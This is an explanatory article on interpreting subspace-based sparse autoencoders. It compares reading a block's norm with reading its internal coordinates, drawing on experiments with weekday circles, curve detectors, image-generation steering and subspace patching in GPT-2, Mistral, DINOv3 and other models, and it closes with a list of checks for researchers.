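|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | (3, 0) | 5 |
| Tuesday | 4 | (1.87, 2.35) | 5 |
| Thursday | 4 | (−2.70, 1.30) | 5 |
| Monday, represented half as strongly | 2 | (1.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| Thursday, represented half as strongly | 2 | (−1.35, 0.65) | 2.5 |

A researcher who labels this block "weekday" is right, but can't tell Monday from Thursday by its norm.

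A network's output can depend on the angle too. Engels and colleagues gave the language model Mistral 7B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They then moved the model's representation of the starting day to points in the plane of the circle, using every combination of 21 radii and 100 angles, and set the rest of the activation to its average. The angle determined which day the model treated as the starting day, so points at the same distance from the center could lead to different answers.

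Positions between the days can also be meaningful. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" is closer to Tuesday on the circle than "very early on Monday" is.

### Counting the lost coordinates

In the main GPT-2 version of SASA, the gated autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi, each token has 20 active blocks of six coordinates, or 120 coordinates in total. A norm readout reduces these to 20 numbers, one per block. Each active block's projection could then be anywhere on a sphere of up to five dimensions with that norm as its radius.

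A norm readout still contains a lot of information. It shows which 20 of the 4,096 blocks are active, and specifying such a set takes about 179 bits.

SASA computes all 4,096 norms before the gate sets most blocks to zero. The activations have 768 dimensions, so by Edidin's theorem the norms from 2 × 768 − 1 = 1,535 generic subspaces would determine an activation up to its sign. SASA has more than twice as many subspaces, so by this count the full set of norms might contain enough information to recover every block's direction.

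The calculation assumes that the subspaces are generic and that each norm is the exact length of a projection. SASA learns its blocks, so they may be related in special ways. Its encoder directions also need not be orthonormal, so its norms may not be exact projection lengths. Recovery could also be very sensitive to noise.

The argument no longer applies after the gate, because the output contains only 20 norms and the fact that the other 4,076 were smaller. That is far too little information to determine 768 numbers. A researcher who inspects one latent at a time has even less information, with only one norm for six coordinates.

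### Predicting the member of a family

Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether a block that detects a family of words also encodes which member is present. They used ten families, including weekdays, countries, colors and animals. For each family, they selected the SASA block that best detected it, or up to six SAE latents, and trained a linear classifier to predict the member from the selected coordinates. On new examples, the classifier's accuracy was 86.2% with SASA and 68.9% with the best SAE. Accuracy was 94.8% with up to four blocks and 86.7% with up to 24 latents.

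The advantage depends on how many coordinates are active. The table gives the scores for a dictionary half as large, with at most six coordinates per family.

| Active coordinates per token | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69.2% | 52.7% |
| 60 | 77.7% | 66.1% |
| 120 | 78.2% | 66.1% |
| 240 | 68.0% | 65.8% |

These results show that a block's coordinates contain information about the member. They don't show how much of that information would be lost by keeping only the norm, because Dalili and Mahdavi report no control in which the classifier gets only the norm. Such a classifier would do no better than chance if every weekday had the same norm, but real norms may differ between weekdays.

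The comparison also puts SAEs at a disadvantage because it included only latents that were active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that responds only to "Monday" would normally be excluded, even though it would identify Mondays very well. An SAE may therefore encode the day better than the measured 68.9%.

Another test in the same study does use the norm alone. A language model reads passages that activate a unit, writes a description of the unit, and uses the description to predict which other passages activate it. For SASA, a block's activity is the norm of its contribution to the reconstruction. The predictions were right 83.2% of the time for SASA and 86.3% to 88.4% for the SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may not capture a block as well when the block combines several related values.

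For example, one GPT-2 block has the automatic label "titles and awards related to sports and competitions". Within the block, the names of sports, championships and awards form three separate clusters. The label doesn't describe this separation, and a label that did would not score higher, because the scoring depends only on whether the block is active. The lower score may therefore be partly due to the choice of readout. The test also used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might write better descriptions.

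The norm isn't always blind to differences within a block. Another GPT-2 block responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, yet the five passages listed with the highest norms all mention weekdays. Their norms range only from 14.5 to 14.9, so they say little about which weekday it is. (Some of this similarity is due to selection, since these are the highest values.)

### Steering toward months and weekdays

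Dalili and Mahdavi also changed Mistral-7B's activations to see whether SASA blocks affect what the model writes. A typical prompt was "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They removed the part of the activation at the first "Monday" in the weekday block's subspace, then measured the total probability of all the weekday names as the next word. In a second experiment, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added a vector from the block.

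| Change to the activation | Probability of any month name | Probability of any weekday name |
|---|---|---|
| None, name present | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Remove the block's part | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| None, name replaced by a noun | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Add the block's vector at double strength | 78.7% | 80.1% |

Removing other blocks or random subspaces of the same size left the probabilities at 84.7% or higher. Adding other vectors of the same length raised them to at most 11.3%. This is good evidence that the selected blocks affect whether the model produces a month or a weekday.

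The experiment was not designed to test whether the blocks affect which member of a family the model predicts. The score is the total for the whole family, so a change from Monday to Thursday would not affect it. The added vector is also an average of the block's contributions for many names. In the weekday example above, averaging over all seven days gives (4, 0, 0), because the positions on the circle cancel and leave only the shared coordinate, which represents weekdays in general.

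### Presence and geometry

Fel and colleagues recommend reading a block in two ways. They use the norm to measure how strongly a concept is present. To see how the concept varies, they collect all the block's contributions to reconstructions, apply principal component analysis, and express each contribution in the resulting axes. On an image, they show the norm as a single-color heatmap and the first three principal coordinates as amounts of red, green and blue.

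For example, Fel and colleagues describe a block in the image model DINOv3 that responds to arches in both viaducts and churches. The norm shows where an arch is, but the coordinates also distinguish its parts, because they change from the bottom of the arch to the top.

The norm does have an advantage for locating a concept. With 64 active units, maps of the norms of four-dimensional blocks were about five times smoother across an image than maps of single directions. This is probably because the activation of a single direction falls as the image changes from one part of a concept to another, while the norm stays high. The energy model's response to a sliding grating is steady for the same reason.

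Fel and colleagues use the coordinates to detect particular kinds of object. For each ImageNet category, they found the block, and the direction within it, that best detected the category. The blocks did better than SAE latents at every sparsity level tested. But they had to fit the direction using labeled images, so the result doesn't show how well the norm would have done.

Fel and colleagues contrast this approach with models of complex cells, which discard the coordinates within a subspace. They argue that these coordinates matter for perception, citing hyperacuity, the ability to see differences in position smaller than the spacing between the eye's detectors.

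In the energy model, the next stage receives only the energy, whereas the next layer of a neural network receives the whole activation. Researchers apply the autoencoder from outside the network, so reading only the norm makes their description invariant but not the network itself.

### A block for curves

The image classifier InceptionV1 has neurons that each detect curves at a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that is active for curves at every orientation. They rotated artificial curves through a full turn and split the changes in the block's contribution into harmonics, components that repeat a whole number of times per turn.

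The first harmonic accounts for 59% of the variance and has a different value at every orientation. The second accounts for 18% and has the same value for curves half a turn apart. The third accounts for 12% and repeats every third of a turn. In a control that contained only the first harmonic plus noise, each higher harmonic accounted for about 0.04% of the variance, so the higher harmonics measured here are not an artifact of the method.

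Suppose each harmonic traces a perfect circle around zero, in its own plane perpendicular to the others. The block's norm is then the same for every orientation, so it shows that a curve is present but not which way the curve faces. The higher harmonics make similar orientations easier to distinguish. For curves 30 degrees apart, the cosine similarity between their contributions is 0.87 with the first harmonic alone and 0.68 with all three. Narrower tuning needs more angular frequencies, as with steerable filters.

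The block understates the higher harmonics in the network's representation. In the network's own response to the curves, the first harmonic has only 44% of the variance, and the second and third have 26% and 17%.

### Choosing a pretzel

The curve experiment examined what a block contains. To test whether a block's coordinates can also control a network's output, Fel and colleagues trained 16-dimensional blocks on SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They prompted it for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen position during four steps of image generation. Different positions produced pretzels with different twists, braids and knots.

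Fel and colleagues did the same for other concepts by fitting a Kohonen map to a block's activations and moving from one point on the map to the next. In the examples for hats, they describe gradual changes in the angle of the brim, the shape of the crown and the hat's orientation. The map's two axes have no particular meaning, but neighboring points tend to give similar images. An ordinary latent can only be increased or decreased along one direction.

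These are selected pictures without a numerical score, so they don't show how reliable the control is. The positions can differ in norm as well as direction, so some of the changes between images could come from the norm. A test with the norm held constant would isolate the effect of direction.

### When the norm is the variable

Sometimes the norm measures the quantity of interest. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects while moving a simulated sun around them and changing its height. They searched the DINOv3 blocks for contributions that followed the lighting. The norm of one three-dimensional block closely followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object at every sun height. Another block followed the amount of cast shadow.

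Both blocks responded to all 12 objects, so they seem to represent lighting rather than a particular shape. Searching many blocks made a good match by chance more likely, but chance alone probably wouldn't produce such consistent results across objects.

In the luminance block, the norm reflects the amount of light as well as whether a concept is present. A method that looked only at directions would miss differences in the amount of light, because it divides out the length. Reading presence from the norm and geometry from the coordinates is therefore a useful starting point, but networks don't always represent things this way.

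A variable can also affect the norm without being fully recoverable from it. If a block has the coordinates $(5, t)$, its norm is $\sqrt{25 + t^2}$. This is about 5.83 whether $t$ is 3 or −3, so the norm gives the size of $t$ but not its sign.

### Do the coordinates mean anything?

Principal component analysis replaces a block's arbitrary axes with axes ordered by variance, but that order needn't match their importance to the network. For the weekday circle, the first component mostly measures intensity, and the circle appears in the second and third. If points fill a circle evenly, the variance is the same along every axis in its plane, so variance doesn't determine which pair of axes to use.

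Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't automatically provide meaningful coordinates, and that they often rely on inspecting blocks by hand. In one GPT-2 block, they show the months arranged in a ring, a picture they obtained by fitting each month's average position to 12 evenly spaced points on a circle. A fit with six coordinates and a constant would explain about 55% of the variance in the target circle on average even if the positions were random, so the picture alone is weak evidence for a ring.

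A block may also hold several merged features, in which case its geometry is that of a mixture. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, while features for different dog breeds might never be active together. In the plane of the weekday circle, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information under every rotation, so no rotation makes them independent.

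By this definition, the GPT-2 block that responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons could hold one feature for time or several features. These categories occupy different regions of a plot, but they would in either case.

### Does the network use them?

Projections with equal norms can affect the next layer differently. Suppose a unit in that layer takes the dot product of a block's projection with (0.6, 0.8). The projections (3, 4), (−4, 3) and (−3, −4) all have norm 5, but the unit's inputs from them are 5, 0 and −5.

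A coordinate can also exist without affecting the task at hand. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months, but in tests by Engels and colleagues it correctly answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions, close to the 7 and 12 expected from guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly. GPT-2 may use its circles for something else, but we can't tell what from their shape.

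*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) divides a model's activation space into perpendicular subspaces, chosen so that each activation has close neighbors within each subspace. The paper interprets a subspace by looking for inputs whose projections onto it point in nearly the same direction. For the word "a" in one GPT-2 passage, four subspaces encoded the word itself, the word before it, its position in the text and the topic.

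This readout ignores the norm, so it has the opposite weakness: in the weekday example, it would treat strong and weak Mondays as identical. It can also fail to distinguish members of a family that share a large coordinate. Huang and Hahn usually accept a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.85. In the example, Monday would match Tuesday (0.86) but not Thursday (0.32).

Huang and Hahn test whether a model uses a subspace by replacing the subspace's coordinates with those from a different input and measuring the change in the output. In one set of prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, each prompt contains a false statement such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", then the start of the same sentence. The model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". It originally gave the copied answer about 60% of the time.

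Replacing one 256-dimensional subspace with its value from a prompt about an invented person raised this to 100%. The model has nothing to recall about an invented person. When the replacement came from a prompt that disrupted only the copying, the rate of recalled answers didn't change. This subspace seems to be involved in recall but not copying. Because the replacement changes both the norm and the direction, the experiment doesn't show which of them matters.

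### Checks for a reader of subspace latents

Several checks can show whether a norm is an adequate summary of a block:

1. Compare inputs with nearly equal norms. If their directions differ in a consistent way, such as by weekday, the label for the norm describes only the family.
2. Train separate classifiers on the norm, the direction and the full coordinates, and test them on new examples. The norm may be enough for a variable like luminance.
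3. Check whether the block holds one feature. Look for a rotation that separates its coordinates into independent parts, and retrain the autoencoder to see whether the same block forms again.
4. Use inputs with known values to find the origin and direction of each axis. Keep some of these inputs for testing, because a fitted circle can look convincing by chance.
5. Change the direction while keeping the norm fixed, then change the norm while keeping the direction fixed. Measure the probability of each member as well as the total for the family.

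The last check needs a control for the size of the change. Turning a projection of norm 5 by 60 degrees moves the activation by a distance of 5, the same as deleting the projection would. A random change of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone. It also helps to move only to positions that the block reaches on real inputs, since a network may respond to an unnatural activation in ways that it normally wouldn't.
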